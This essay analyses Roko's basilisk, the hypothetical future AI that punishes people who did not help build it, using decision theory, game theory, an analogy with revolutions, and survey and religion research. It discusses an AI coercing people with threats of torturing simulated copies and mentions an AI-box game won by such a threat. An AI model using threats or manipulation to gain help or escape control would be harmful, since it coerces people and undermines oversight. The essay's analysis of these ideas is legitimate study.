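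Some of Pascal's defenders accept this but argue that some gods are more plausible than others. Jeff Jordan would dismiss gods with no tradition behind them, while William Lycan and George Schlesinger favour a perfect being because it is the simplest hypothesis. Neither test gives much support to the punishing AI. The idea dates only from a 2010 forum post, and it isn't simple, since it requires a machine that cares about who gave money to whom before it existed.

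Duncan thinks that people can't rank even the gods' probabilities precisely enough. A god who saves only Christians has the support of scripture, which Duncan considers extremely weak evidence. A god who saves only sceptics has no scripture, but would behave less badly than the first god, because he would reward people for not believing things without good evidence. Duncan thinks both gods are so unlikely that no one can tell which is slightly more likely, so the wager favours neither belief nor unbelief.

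Ranking also creates a problem for someone who is confident she can do it. If she thought *pq* exceeded *r* by one part in a billion, and *L* was large enough, she would have to give the punisher everything she owned. If she read a slightly better argument for the other side the next day, she would have to spend whatever she had left on stopping the punisher.

### Refusing to follow tiny chances

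A person can avoid this by rejecting the idea that a large enough loss always makes up for a tiny chance, but Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, show that rejecting it is harder than it looks. A dying woman has a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives her ten years with probability 0.999, and she accepts. He then offers a hundred years with 0.999 times that probability, and so on. Each exchange looks good. After 50,000 of them, her ticket is for a number of years written as 1 followed by 50,000 zeros, but it has less than one chance in a billion trillion of working, and she dies that night.

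She must either accept every exchange, which Beckstead and Thomas call reckless, or at some point turn down a vastly greater benefit to avoid a tiny extra risk, which they call timid. Her only other option is to deny that if A is better than B, and B is better than C, then A must be better than C. *Tiny probabilities of great value* discusses recklessness under the name "fanaticism". Recklessness makes a person vulnerable to muggers, and to the basilisk if *pq* is greater than *r*.

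One way to be timid is to hold that there is a limit to how bad anything can be. In the original example, if no fate could be worse than a loss of 400 million, contributing would avoid an expected loss of at most 4,000, and the person should refuse. But this works only if the limit is low enough, and Beckstead and Thomas doubt there is any limit, since another year of suffering doesn't seem less bad because many years came before it. A limit also has strange results. If a thousand years of torture were already very close to the worst possible fate, the person might prefer a 50 per cent chance of a million years of torture to a 50.1 per cent chance of a thousand.

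Another way is to treat very small chances as zero, which Monton recommends in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility* (2019). He argues that, in some situations, people who always maximize expected utility will very probably end up needlessly poor and close to death. Leben similarly suggests that people should act on a risk only if it passes some threshold of plausibility. A lawsuit claimed that the Large Hadron Collider might create a black hole and destroy the Earth. Most physicists thought this extremely unlikely, and they switched the collider on in 2008 even though none of them had declared it impossible.

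It is hard to decide where to put the threshold. To ignore the punisher in the original example, the person would have to ignore a risk of one in 100,000. Someone who took that risk of death every day for thirty years would have about a one in ten chance of dying from it. The result also depends on how she divides up the possibilities. She could ignore a hundred possible punishers one at a time because each fell below her threshold, even if the chance that at least one of them would exist was well above it.

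Being unsure which approach is right doesn't help either. Beckstead and Thomas argue that someone who weighs the rival theories by expected utility will be reckless if she gives any credence at all to a reckless theory. Each reply therefore has a drawback, but people facing the basilisk may not have to accept one, because even a reckless person has no reason to contribute if *pq* is no greater than *r*.

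### Would an AI punish refusers or contributors?

The LessWrong post *many gods refutation and instrumental goals proper one* uses the many-gods objection against acausal blackmail. A commenter replied that people won't choose an AI at random from all possible minds, so the objection needs an estimate of which AIs are likely. This reply slightly strengthens the case for the basilisk. An AI that punishes people for not helping to build it has a recognisable motive, which is to get help, whereas an AI known to punish its own contributors would put people off building it. People have also been telling stories about the basilisk for years, and one of those people might try to build it.

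On the other hand, an AI could have several reasons to punish contributors. In the short story *Roko's Wager* (Roth, 2022), the basilisk takes revenge on its creators for bringing it into a world of boredom and pain. An AI that resented being created would be a strange accident, but so would one that resented people for failing to create it. An AI that defeated the one punishing non-contributors might also punish its rival's supporters.

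A government, or a benevolent AI, might regard contributors as people who had knowingly tried to build a torturer. Punishing them could deter others who might be working on another punisher. The punisher has no such reason to punish refusers, because the time when they could have helped it has passed. But a decent government would imprison contributors rather than torture them, so their loss would be much smaller than *L*. If that loss were 1,000,000 and *L* were 1,000,000,000, its probability would have to be one in 100 to count as much in the rule as an *r* of one in 100,000.

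One could reasonably guess that an AI would be more likely to punish refusers than contributors, but the basilisk argument needs more than a guess because it concludes that contributing is the best choice. Someone who thinks the two chances of punishment are equal should refuse, because the large possible losses cancel out and contributing also means giving up *c*. Someone who can't compare the chances has a harder choice, since being unable to compare them doesn't make them equal. Still, she knows she would lose *c* by contributing, and she has no definite benefit to weigh against that loss.

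### AIs that ask for less

Another problem is that there might be several possible punishers, each demanding help only for itself. Roko's AI demanded all of a person's disposable income, which nobody can give to more than one of them. Suppose ten rival designs share the 0.01 chance in the original example equally, and each demands 5,000. Paying one would avoid an expected loss of only 1,000, and paying all ten would cost 50,000 to avoid an expected loss of 10,000. The person could instead give money to AI research in general, but this would also help harmless designs, and a punisher might not count it as a contribution.

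If possible AIs are competing for people's help, as the commenter on Bensinger's post imagined, the punisher's terms are also poor. An AI that made the same threat but asked for 5 instead of 5,000 would offer far better terms, and one that only offered rewards would be better still. So if people in the present responded to such terms, they would help the more generous AIs, and the punisher's *p* would fall.

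The weakness, as another commenter replied, is that such an AI need not keep its word. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, suggest that an AI could make its promises credible by changing its goals so that it would count breaking its word as a serious loss, and letting others see the change. But an AI that doesn't exist can't do this, and Miller and colleagues think that one quickly becoming the most powerful agent in the world would probably not bother.

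If people can't believe a future AI's promises or threats, the punisher's threat shouldn't move them. If they can, the AIs with better terms should attract more help. The punisher would do better only if people believed its threats but not its rivals' promises, yet carrying out either would require an AI to give something up after it already has what it wanted.

### Death and simulated copies

If the person dies before the AI exists, it can't punish her in any ordinary way. In the original example, contributing is worthwhile only if *q* is above 0.0005. Suppose her chance of being punished is 0.001 if she lives to see the AI and zero if she dies first. Then she should refuse if she has less than an even chance of living to see it, because *q* is below 0.0005.

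The usual reply is that the AI would punish a simulated copy of her instead, but it would need a great deal of information to make one. It might use her emails and photographs to make something that sounded like her, but it would have to invent most of her memories. A detailed scan of her brain would be more useful, but few people leave one behind. If the AI had to guess, it could make thousands of different people who all fit the records equally well, and it couldn't tell which was most like her.

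Even if the copy were perfect, its suffering might not be a loss to her. In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit imagines a machine that records the state of every cell in his body, destroys the body, and builds an exact replica on Mars. People would disagree about whether he survives this. In another version, the machine leaves the original alive on Earth, where he can talk to his replica. They are clearly two people in one sense, since one can be in pain while the other is not. Parfit concluded that identity is not what matters, and that having a replica psychologically connected to you in the right way is about as good as ordinary survival.

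Someone who agrees with Parfit may have reason to fear for a perfect copy as she fears for herself, but someone who thinks she is a particular living body will expect to feel nothing when the AI tortures her copy. The blog post *I probably should have worked in a Matrix reference* takes a similar view. It accepts that conscious characters in a simulation are an unsettling idea, but not that it should matter much if one of them has your name. A person whose view falls between these might care somewhat about an imperfect copy. If she counted its suffering as a tenth of her own, *L* would fall to 100 million in the original example. Contributing would then avoid an expected loss of only 1,000, so she should refuse.

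She might also care about the copy as she would about a stranger. But then the AI doesn't need a copy of her, because it could threaten to torture anyone, just as Yudkowsky's mugger threatens to kill people his victim has never met. If she cares about strangers, she also has to count everyone else the AI would hurt, and contributing would make their suffering more likely. Depending on the numbers, concern for others could be a stronger reason to refuse than to contribute.

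### Might she already be a copy?

Another suggestion is that the person may already be a simulated copy, in which case the punishment could begin at any moment. Suppose the AI has a 1 per cent chance of existing and, if it exists, will run 99 copies of her life up to the moment she decides. Neither she nor the copies can tell which of them is the original.

Her chance of being a copy depends on how she counts. She could start with the 1 per cent chance that there are any copies. If there are, 99 of the 100 versions of her are copies, so her chance of being one is just under 1 per cent. Or she could compare the expected numbers of originals and copies. There is always one original, and there are 0.99 copies on average, so her chance of being a copy is about 50 per cent. Philosophers disagree about which method is right. Under the second, the AI could make her almost certain that she was a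 copy by planning to run enough of them.

Even so, a simulated copy has little reason to contribute, because the AI already exists and she would be giving simulated money to a simulated project. A follower of functional decision theory (FDT) would answer that the original will make the same choice as the copy, so the copy's choice also determines whether the original contributes. This explains how her contribution could help the AI, but it doesn't explain why the AI would punish her for refusing.

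She also can't infer what the AI wants from the fact that it is simulating her. It might be looking for people who refuse to help build it, looking for people who would help build a torturer, or studying twenty-first-century history. A commenter on *Pascal's Mugging* observed that, if we live in a simulation, typing QWERTYUIOP could conceivably cause almost endless suffering in the world outside. The commenter typed it anyway, because they had no reason to think doing so was more likely to cause suffering than to prevent it.

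## When the choice depends on what everyone else does

The rule for one person treats *p*, the chance that the punisher comes to exist without her help, as fixed. But *p* depends mostly on how many other people contribute, and they face the same choice. People who would all prefer the AI never to exist could end up building it because each expects the others to.

### A game for a hundred people

Suppose 100 people each decide whether to contribute, without seeing what the others do. The punishing AI is built only if at least 60 contribute. A contributor gives up 1 (*c*), a refuser loses 5 (*L*) if the AI punishes her, and the AI harms everybody by a further 2 (*H*). For now, the AI is certain to punish refusers, so *q* is 1. One person's result then depends on how many of the other 99 contribute.

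| Others who contribute | She contributes | She refuses |
|---|---|---|
| 58 or fewer | −1 | 0 |
| Exactly 59 | −3 | 0 |
| 60 or more | −3 | −7 |

If all 100 contribute, each gets −3. Anyone who switched to refusing would get −7, because the other 99 would build the AI without her. If nobody contributes, each gets 0, and anyone who switched to contributing would lose 1 and gain nothing. Both outcomes are therefore Nash equilibria.

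No number of contributors between none and all is stable. If between 1 and 59 people contribute, they are wasting their money and would do better to stop. If exactly 60 contribute, any of them could prevent the AI by dropping out. If more than 60 contribute, the remaining refusers would do better to join them. Everyone prefers the outcome in which nobody contributes, but once people expect everyone to contribute, nobody can change that outcome alone.

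A person who is unsure what the others will do can ignore the rare case in which exactly 59 of them contribute. By contributing, she gives up 1 to avoid a loss of 5 that she faces only if enough others contribute. Contributing is better if she thinks the chance that enough others will contribute is above *c*/*L*, or 20 per cent. *H* drops out of the comparison, as *pH* did in the rule for one person.

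If she doubts that the AI would follow through, she needs more confidence that the others will contribute. The chance that enough of them will contribute has to exceed 40 per cent if *q* is 50 per cent, and 80 per cent if *q* is 25 per cent. Once *q* falls below 20 per cent, she has no reason to contribute, however confident she is about the others. At 15 per cent, a refuser expects to lose only 0.75 from punishment even if all the others contribute, which is less than the 1 she would lose by contributing. Everybody contributing is then no longer an equilibrium, and the only one left is for nobody to contribute.

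The 20 per cent figure depends on the punishment being only five times as bad as the sacrifice. In the earlier example, the punishment was 200,000 times as bad, so the bad equilibrium would survive until *q* fell below one in 200,000. If people imagine a terrible enough punishment, and don't imagine a rival AI that might punish contributors, even a very small chance that the AI would carry it out could keep them contributing.

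### Which expectations can make themselves true

Small changes in what people expect of each other can reverse what they all do. If a person thinks each of the other 99 has a 50 per cent chance of contributing, independently of the rest, the chance that at least 60 will contribute is about 2 per cent, and she refuses. If she thinks each has a 60 per cent chance, the chance of reaching 60 rises to about 50 per cent, and she contributes.

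When some people are more frightened than others, contributions from the most frightened can also lead the rest to contribute. Suppose ten of the hundred are so afraid that they contribute whatever happens. Another ten will contribute once they see ten people doing it, another ten once they see twenty, and so on until everyone has joined. If the second group were slightly braver and waited for twenty contributors instead of ten, the process would stop at ten, although the population would be almost as frightened as before.

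Nick Land coined the word "hyperstition" in 1995 for ideas that help make themselves real, and people have applied it to the basilisk. The word fits the AI's existence better than its behaviour. If people expect others to contribute, they may contribute too, and the AI may be built as they expected. But their fear gives the AI no reason to punish anyone. If all 100 contributed, nobody would find out whether the AI would have punished anyone who refused.

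This makes the basilisk weaker than a bank run, the usual example of a fear that comes true because people share it. A depositor who knows her bank is sound still has a reason to withdraw her money if others are about to, because their withdrawals can ruin the bank. But someone who is confident that the AI would spare refusers has no reason to contribute, however many frightened people do. Other people's fear raises *p* but not *q*, unless resentful contributors build the punishment into the AI.

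### How people might settle on one outcome

The two drivers on an unmarked road can rely on custom to choose a side. Economists have found an answer that works without a custom in the theory of global games. These are coordination games in which each player has only a private, slightly inaccurate estimate of something that affects everyone's results. *Global Games* (Morris and Shin, 2000) begins with an example from the economists Carlsson and van Damme.

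Two people each decide whether to invest. An investor gets θ if the other invests too and θ − 1 if the other doesn't, while staying out always gives 0. If both know θ and it lies between 0 and 1, there are two equilibria, one where both invest and one where both stay out. But suppose each has only a private estimate of θ.

1. Someone whose estimate is below 0 stays out, whatever she expects the other to do.
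2. Someone whose estimate is just above 0 thinks the other's is as likely to be lower than hers as higher. There is roughly an even chance that the other will stay out, so she expects to lose by investing and stays out too.
3. The same reasoning then applies to someone with a slightly higher estimate, and it continues up to ½.
4. Someone whose estimate is above 1 invests whatever the other does, and from there the reasoning works downward, again as far as ½.

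One equilibrium remains, in which each person invests only if their estimate of θ is above ½. But both would gain by investing together whenever θ is above 0, so they sometimes miss that gain.

The result carries over to large groups. Someone right at the cutoff has no idea whether most people's estimates are higher or lower than hers, so every possible share of people investing seems equally likely to her. Morris and Shin show that players can reach the equilibrium simply by treating every share as equally likely and choosing the best response.

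In the game for a hundred people, this means giving each number of other contributors from 0 to 99 a 1 per cent chance. With a threshold of 60, there are enough contributors without her in 40 cases out of 100, and in one more case her contribution is decisive. If she contributes, she expects −1 − (0.41 × 2), or −1.82. If she refuses, she expects 0.40 × −7, or −2.80, which is worse, so she should contribute.

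With a threshold of 90, the others reach it without her in only 10 of the 100 cases, and her contribution raises that to 11. Her expected payoff is −1 − (0.11 × 2) = −1.22 if she contributes and 0.10 × −7 = −0.70 if she refuses, so she should refuse. She should contribute when the threshold is 79 or lower and refuse when it is 80 or higher.

The harm that the AI does to everyone hardly affects whether she should contribute. With a threshold of 60, she should still contribute if *H* were 90 instead of 2, because she has only a 1 per cent chance of causing that harm. A hundred people following the shortcut would then build a machine that did each of them 18 times as much harm as the punishment they were trying to avoid. Morris and Shin note that people in such games can end up with an outcome that all of them would be better off without. Follow-through matters much more, because if *q* were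 below 51 per cent, she should refuse by the shortcut even with a threshold of 60.

The shortcut probably doesn't apply to the basilisk, though. The reasoning in Carlsson and van Damme's example starts from both ends of the range, where a person's best choice doesn't depend on anyone else. If people have private estimates of *q*, only one of these ends exists. Someone who puts *q* below 20 per cent refuses whatever the others do, but nobody should contribute alone, however sure she is of the punishment, because the AI would never arrive. The reasoning can therefore rule out contributing but not refusing. A person who puts *q* at 21 per cent would contribute only if she were almost certain that enough others would, and about half of them probably have lower estimates than hers, so she refuses. With a threshold of 60, the same reasoning rules out contributing for estimates up to about 50 per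 cent. Above that, both equilibria survive.

People might instead have private estimates of how many contributors the AI needs. If they thought it might need none, or more than the number of people available, those with very low estimates would contribute whatever others did, and those with very high estimates would refuse whatever others did. Reasoning from these two extremes, people would contribute if their estimates were below about 80.

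All of this assumes that people learn most of what they know separately. *Common Belief Foundations of Global Games* (Morris and Shin, 2007) lists the objection that information everyone can see, such as a market price, may let people coordinate and so bring back more than one equilibrium. The objection is serious here because nobody has private evidence about a machine that doesn't exist, and people who have heard of the basilisk have mostly read the same few articles about it.

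Public statements can matter a lot in such a situation. Morris and Shin observe that financial markets seem to overreact when central bankers merely repeat what everyone knows. They argue that this can be rational, because a trader who hears the announcement also learns that other traders have heard it. Similarly, a front-page report that thousands of people had given money out of fear of the basilisk would contain no news about any AI, but readers might wonder what other readers would do. Yudkowsky's deletion of Roko's post had a little of this effect on outsiders. For now, though, hardly anyone expects a large part of the population to contribute out of fear, and that shared expectation keeps people at the harmless equilibrium.

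### How a threat changes a free-rider problem

People who want to build something for everybody's benefit usually have the opposite problem, because nobody wants to pay for it. Suppose the AI punished no one and was worth 10 to each of the hundred people. If all of them contributed, each would end up with 9. But a person does better by keeping her 1 unless exactly 59 others contribute. She gets the AI for free if the others build it, and saves her money if they don't. Economists call something like this a public good, because nobody can stop people who didn't pay from benefiting, and they call those people free riders.

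A threat of punishment removes the advantage of free riding, because someone who leaves the work to others ends up worse off than the contributors if the AI is built. The AI Roko originally described would have used the threat in this way, to get more money from donors who already wanted it to exist. The economist Mancur Olson called rewards and punishments that depend on whether a person has contributed "selective incentives", and thought that large groups could not act together without them. Punishment has one advantage over reward, which is that a threat that persuades everyone never has to be carried out, while a promised reward has to be given to every contributor.

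Free riding can also help the punisher. Refusing to build the AI takes no effort, but campaigning to stop others from building it takes time and money, and everyone benefits from the campaign whether or not they took part.

### Joining a revolution out of fear

The closest human parallel is joining a revolution for fear of what the winners will do to those who stayed at home. The economist Gordon Tullock gave the standard account of why people wouldn't join at all in *The paradox of revolution* (1971), which treated a better government as a public good. *Revolutions and rational choice* (Courtois, Nessah and Tazdaït, 2024) simplifies his reasoning. If *V* is the value of a new government to someone, *d* the chance that her joining decides the outcome, and *c* what she expects to lose by joining, she should join only if *dV* is greater than *c*. With a *V* of 1,000 and a *d* of one in 10,000,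 joining gains her only 0.1, so if she expects to lose 10 through injury or arrest, she should stay at home and hope the others win.

Yet huge crowds have sometimes taken part in revolutions. Tullock argued that people also join for private rewards, such as a post in the new government, or for the excitement, though he thought people would not run severe risks for fun. Fear of the winners would also give people a private reason to join. Suppose the revolution has an even chance of success and, if it succeeds, the winners will impose a loss of 30 on everyone who stayed at home. Staying at home now has an expected loss of 15, so she should join, even if she cares nothing about the new government. This applies the single person's rule to a revolution instead of the AI.

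The French Revolution provides some evidence that movements do this. Rouanet (2024), in *On the tendency of revolutions to devour their own children*, argues that revolutionaries can overcome Tullock's paradox by punishing the supporters who do the least. Each supporter then has to do a little more than somebody else, which raises everyone's effort. This resembles Roko's idea of an AI that torments the least generous half of its donors.

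In September 1793, organisers went round the workshops of Paris forcing men to stop work and join a protest. Later that month, the National Convention decreed eight days in prison for any woman found without a revolutionary cockade. If they caught her again, the authorities would hold her as a suspect until the end of the war. In January 1794, the secret police reported that people were cancelling their subscriptions to *Le Vieux Cordelier*, a newspaper that had called for clemency, because they were afraid of being taken for moderates. They bought it from street sellers instead.

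The police report shows that fear changed what people did in public but didn't stop them from reading the paper. Outward loyalty may be enough for a movement that wants crowds and cockades, but someone building an AI needs people's money and skilled work. Rouanet also acknowledges that revolutionaries had other reasons for violence against one another, including struggles for power, so the case is consistent with his theory but doesn't prove it.

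Research elsewhere has paid much more attention to rewards than to punishments. Courtois and colleagues describe the political scientist Samuel Popkin's study of Vietnam, where movements won over peasants by helping them in court against landlords or getting their rents reduced, and gave this help only to those who joined. According to Courtois and colleagues, no researcher has worked out when a movement would do better to use punishments instead of rewards.

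Popkin also found that misery alone did not explain when people rebelled. A famine around 1900 killed thirty thousand people in central Vietnam without causing widespread protest, but peasants in the same area revolted in 1930, when more than three hundred Communists were there to organise them. Apolte (2015), in *Gordon Tullock’s Theory of Dictatorship and Revolution*, reaches a similar conclusion from a mathematical model. People in the model estimate how many others are disloyal from what they saw before. If that number passes a critical level, the government is less likely to survive and punish the rebels, so more people join, until everyone has. If it stays below that level, the revolt dies out. Apolte concludes that nobody can infer the chance of an uprising from how badly off people are. People's fear of the basilisk would be just as poor a guide to whether they would build it.

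A movement that rewards or punishes others also needs first members, who must organise it before anyone can reward or punish them. Courtois and colleagues call this the first-mover paradox. Conviction may partly explain why people go first. In January 1917, Lenin told an audience of young workers in Zurich that his generation might not live to see the decisive battles of the revolution. In the game for a hundred people, nobody has a reason to go first, so the punisher's earliest supporters would need some motive besides fear of it, such as profit or fame. If 50 of the hundred were already helping for such reasons, only ten more would have to join out of fear. But those 50 would have to be building the punisher itself, and people who build AI for profit have no obvious reason to build a machine that tortures those who didn't invest.

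The comparison with revolution fails because a revolutionary movement exists while it is making its threats. It can punish somebody today as a warning to the neighbours. It can keep lists, send letters and march through the streets to show its strength. If people stop believing its threats, it can carry one out. Each of these acts raises the *q* or the *p* that people have in mind, and the future AI can do none of them.

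### When most of the group will give in

The case for refusing threats is strongest when one target faces one threatener. A 2014 LessWrong post, *Blackmail, continued*, considers threats against a group whose members can't coordinate. Its example is plea bargaining in the United States, where a prosecutor threatens a defendant with a long list of charges to get him to plead guilty to a lesser one. To keep the threat credible, prosecutors occasionally have to put someone who refuses a deal on trial and ask for a terrible sentence. A defendant who announces that he will never accept a deal therefore gives them a reason to choose him.

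The post argues that if all the defendants followed updateless decision theory, they would all refuse and prosecutors would stop making the threat. But most people don't follow it and prosecutors can't read minds, so the post concludes that even a perfect updateless agent must sometimes give in.

A few refusers make little difference to the threatener. With the payoffs from the two-move game, if 1,000 people would give in to a threat and 10 would refuse, the threatener gains 10,000 from the first group and loses 10 on the second.

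One commenter on the post proposed that the refusers set up a common defence fund and make their membership obvious, so that the threatener would leave them alone. Another replied that this works only if everyone else knows that the threatener can tell members from non-members. Otherwise, people who saw a refuser go free would try refusing too, which would give the threatener a reason to punish members. A third thought that a typical prosecutor follows a fixed routine and wouldn't notice such signals.

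The defendants face a prosecutor whatever they decide, but the hundred people can prevent their punisher from existing, because it will exist only if enough of them contribute. With a threshold of 60, any 41 people who are certain to refuse can prevent it, even if fear leads the other 59 to contribute. With a threshold of 90, 11 are enough. They don't have to deter the AI, and it doesn't have to know anything about their policy.

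But if only five contributors are needed, 96 people would have to refuse. This may be more realistic, since a few thousand engineers with rich backers might be enough, and they are a tiny part of humanity. An ordinary person's refusal would then make little difference, although the refusal of someone with rare skills or a lot of money could still matter.

### Keeping people from building it

An agreement not to build the punisher would be easier to keep than most. Unlike a player in the prisoner's dilemma, a person who trusts the others to keep it has no reason to break it, because she gets 0 by refusing and −1 by contributing.

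It is hard to know whom to trust, because even a contributor would rather the others refused. She gets −1 if the AI never arrives and −3 if it does, so she has a reason to promise to refuse, and to urge everyone else to refuse, while secretly contributing. People frightened enough to need reassurance will therefore want more than promises. Morris and Shin describe the same problem in the investment game. If each player benefits when the other invests, whatever she does herself, each will want to persuade the other to invest, so neither can rely on what the other says.

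A law could change the payoffs by fining contributors. If each contributor were certain to be fined more than 4, contributing would be the worse choice even for someone who expected everyone else to do it, since she would lose more than 5 to avoid a loss of 5. If the government caught only half of the contributors, the fine would have to be more than 8. With a threshold of 60, a guaranteed fine of 1 would be enough to deter someone who thought every number of contributors equally likely. The government would have to collect the fines before the AI arrived, since it might not be able to afterwards.

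It could also reward people for keeping to an agreement. Ogbo, Song and Han (2025), in *Evolution of Coordination Through Institutional Incentives*, simulated a population of 100 firms in which pairs did best by adopting different technologies. Firms could first agree to do this, and some then broke the agreement. With the same budget, rewarding firms that complied produced more coordination than penalizing those that didn't, especially when the budget was small. This only loosely supports using rewards here, because nobody was threatening the firms. Paying a whole population not to build something would also be far more expensive than fining the few who tried.

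Monitoring would help in a different way, by showing people that the others weren't contributing. A person refuses as long as she thinks the chance of 60 other contributors is below 20 per cent, so if inspectors regularly found only three or four, most people would stop worrying. But if the inspectors announced that they had found 58, they might frighten the rest into joining. None of these measures would do much about laboratories and states racing one another to build a powerful AI, which would have other reasons to continue.

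A government might do better to regulate the punishment instead of the contributions. It could let people build AI but forbid designs that would harm those who hadn't helped, and have inspectors examine the most advanced systems before anyone used them. The inspectors could make some mistakes, because in the game for a hundred people they would only have to convince everyone that *q* was below 20 per cent. Nobody would then have a reason to contribute out of fear, whatever they expected the others to do.

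## Whether such threats move people in practice

If the last step of the basilisk argument is right, people who hear about the punishing AI will help to build it. The idea has been public since 2010, long enough to see whether they do. It has certainly frightened some people, but there is very little evidence that it has led anyone to help.

### People who heard the argument

Roko expected readers to doubt that anyone could take the punishment seriously enough to act on it. According to the extract in *Roko's basilisk*, he replied that one person at the Singularity Institute had been "severely worried by this, to the point of having terrible nightmares". The report is secondhand, and the person wished to remain anonymous. They were also at the institute the threat was supposed to help, and Roko didn't claim that the nightmares had made them give more.

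Others saw distress too. A RationalWiki editor recalled starting the site's article on the basilisk because LessWrong readers kept emailing him about it. They were obsessing over the idea even though they knew it was silly, and the ban kept them from discussing it on the forum. The anthropologist Beth Singler, in *Roko’s Basilisk or Pascal’s?* (2018), describes "uproar and anxiety" on the forum. She treats the episode as an example of implicit religion, in which people who reject religion return to its stories and arguments. Her study helps explain why the idea felt so powerful to a group of committed atheists, but their distress doesn't show that they helped build such an AI.

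The best figures come from a survey of LessWrong's current and former users. *2016 LessWrong Diaspora Survey Analysis* (2016) reports that 1,469 of the 3,083 people who took part gave an opinion on Roko's basilisk argument. Of those, 75 (5.1 per cent) thought it was correct, another 23.1 per cent thought it was correct but that its conclusions didn't apply for other reasons, and 71.8 per cent thought it was wrong. The 5.1 per cent may be too high, because eight of the 75 had also said that they didn't know what the basilisk was.

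The survey also asked for the longest time people had ever spent worrying about it.

| Longest time spent worrying | Respondents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| None | 714 | 47.0% |
| A minute or less | 535 | 35.2% |
| An hour | 176 | 11.6% |
| Between a day and a week | 80 | 5.3% |
| A month or longer | 13 | 0.9% |

Most people who worried about the basilisk stopped within an hour. Only 1.8 per cent of respondents were worrying about it when they took the survey, and another 3.7 per cent said they worried about everything. People with anxiety disorders or obsessive-compulsive disorder were especially likely to have felt anxious about it. For a few people the worry lasted years, but this was rare even in the community that knew the idea best. However, the survey may have missed people whom the basilisk had driven away from the community.

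The survey's questions about donations are its closest test of the prediction. People who thought the argument was correct were about twice as likely as others to have donated to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and so were people who had ever worried about it. Fear of the threat could explain this, but so could concern about other dangers from AI, which people who take the basilisk seriously probably share. The 75 believers gave $6,601, about five per cent of all the donations that respondents reported, which is no more than their share of the respondents. Among those who had worried, the most common donation was ten dollars, but someone who expected torture for giving less than she could would almost certainly have given more.

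These donations also went to a group trying to make AI safe, which is the kind of work Roko imagined his AI pressuring people to support. The survey had no question about whether fear had led anyone to work on a punishing AI, or on AI in general.

The blogger Ziz LaSota feared something close to the opposite. In 2025, The New York Times reported that she had been preoccupied with the basilisk and quoted her blog, where she wrote that she had come to believe "a coalition of all unfriendly A.I.s" would torture her until the end of the universe if she kept trying to save the world. In the rule for one person, this risk is *r*, the chance of punishment for having contributed. If she had acted on this fear, it would have driven her away from work on AI safety. Her case shows that someone can take acausal threats very seriously without feeling pushed in the direction Roko described.

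A few claims suggest that such threats can move people. A commenter on *A few misconceptions surrounding Roko’s basilisk* mentioned an experiment in which one person plays an AI trapped in a box and tries to persuade another to let it out. As far as he knew, a player had once won with a similar argument, in which the AI threatens to torture simulated copies of the guard. This is hearsay about a game, and the AI in the game, unlike a future AI, can talk to the person it threatens. The LessWrong post *Roko’s basilisk may work on humans* asks whether readers have already become "ensnared" and advises anxious readers to stop and come back later. That advice is sensible, but a reader's fear would show only that the post had frightened her, since no AI would have played any part in it.

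Bensinger could find nobody in 2015 who had used the argument to raise money, but someone now has. *Beyond the Infohazard* (ACCESS Newswire, 2026), a press release, describes a website that keeps a permanent public record of people who support AI safety and gives them points for donating. The organisers' appeal is that a future superintelligence might search the archives and find nothing in favour of people who stayed silent. This appeal comes from living people, not from an AI. The organisers claim to hold more than $350,000, but that figure comes from their own advertising. Even if it is accurate, it doesn't show how many donors gave out of fear rather than curiosity or amusement.

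### Being polite to chatbots

Many people say "please" and "thank you" to chatbots, and some joke that they do it so the machines will spare them later. In December 2024 the publisher Future, which owns the technology site TechRadar, surveyed people in the United States and Britain about their politeness to AI. Among the Americans, 67 per cent said they were polite, including 55 per cent who said it was the right thing to do and 12 per cent who were thinking of a robot uprising.

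The 12 per cent are weak evidence that people give in to a basilisk, because the answer is easy to give as a joke and, even for sincere users, saying "please" takes almost no effort. In the rule for contributing, nearly any fear is sufficient when *c* is close to zero. These users were also trying to be on good terms with a machine that already existed, rather than helping to create it. When someone wondered in April 2025 how much electricity such courtesies used, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, replied that it was tens of millions of dollars well spent, adding "you never know", though this should not be read as a statement of company policy.

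The singer Grimes made the same kind of joke in 2018. According to publicity for her song "We Appreciate Power", future AI overlords would be less likely to delete the offspring of people who had listened to it. If listening to a pop song were enough to satisfy the punisher, people could easily obey the threat without helping to build the AI.

### Fear of gods who punish

Religion provides a better test, because billions of people have believed in a punisher they can't see. In *Moralistic gods, supernatural punishment and the expansion of human sociality* (2016), Purzycki and colleagues tested whether people who believed their god knew about and punished bad behaviour would treat distant strangers of the same religion more fairly. They studied 591 people in eight communities, including hunter-gatherers in Tanzania and villagers in Fiji and Siberia.

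Each player had 30 coins, two cups and a die with two colours on its sides. Before every roll, she silently chose a cup. If one colour came up, she was supposed to put a coin in that cup, and if the other came up, in the other cup. In one version, one cup was for the player herself and the other was for a distant stranger of her religion. In another, the player's own cup was replaced by one for a member of her religion in her community. Nobody else knew which cup she had chosen, so she could cheat on any roll without being caught. But honest players would put an average of 15 coins in each cup, so the researchers could detect cheating across a group but couldn't prove it against any one person.

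People who described their god as more punishing and better informed gave more coins to the distant strangers. The difference was small, roughly a coin or two out of thirty. A follow-up by Lang, Purzycki and colleagues, *Moralizing gods, impartiality and religious parochialism across 15 societies* (2019), repeated the coin game with 2,228 participants and added a game in which players decided how to divide money. Belief in watchful, punishing gods again went with less favouritism toward people nearby and more generosity to distant members of the same religion. The results for people of other religions varied from place to place.

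This is evidence, though not proof, that fear of an unseen punisher can affect behaviour when no human being is watching. Researchers can't randomly assign religious beliefs, and communities that teach belief in a stern god may also teach fairness in other ways. Shariff and Rhemtulla (2012), in *Divergent effects of beliefs in heaven and hell on national crime rates*, found a similar pattern across 67 countries, where more belief in hell was associated with less crime and more belief in heaven with more crime. This comparison is weaker still because countries differ in so many other ways.

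The gods in these studies have several advantages over the punisher. Believers think the gods already exist and are watching them. Parents and neighbours teach children what the gods want, and adults keep one another in the habit by praying together. When someone falls ill after doing wrong, people may see it as a punishment, so the gods appear to carry out their threats. The gods also want something most people already approve of, such as dealing honestly with strangers, and in the experiments this required giving up a few coins. The punisher has no such community of believers, and it wants people to make a large sacrifice for something nearly everyone would condemn.

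### Certainty, severity and delay

The basilisk relies on an enormous punishment to make up for a tiny chance of receiving it. Governments have tried something like this with long prison sentences. The criminologist Daniel Nagin reviewed the results in *Deterrence in the Twenty-First Century* (2013) and concluded that the certainty of being caught deters people far more than severe punishment does. He found little evidence that lengthening already long sentences prevents much crime.

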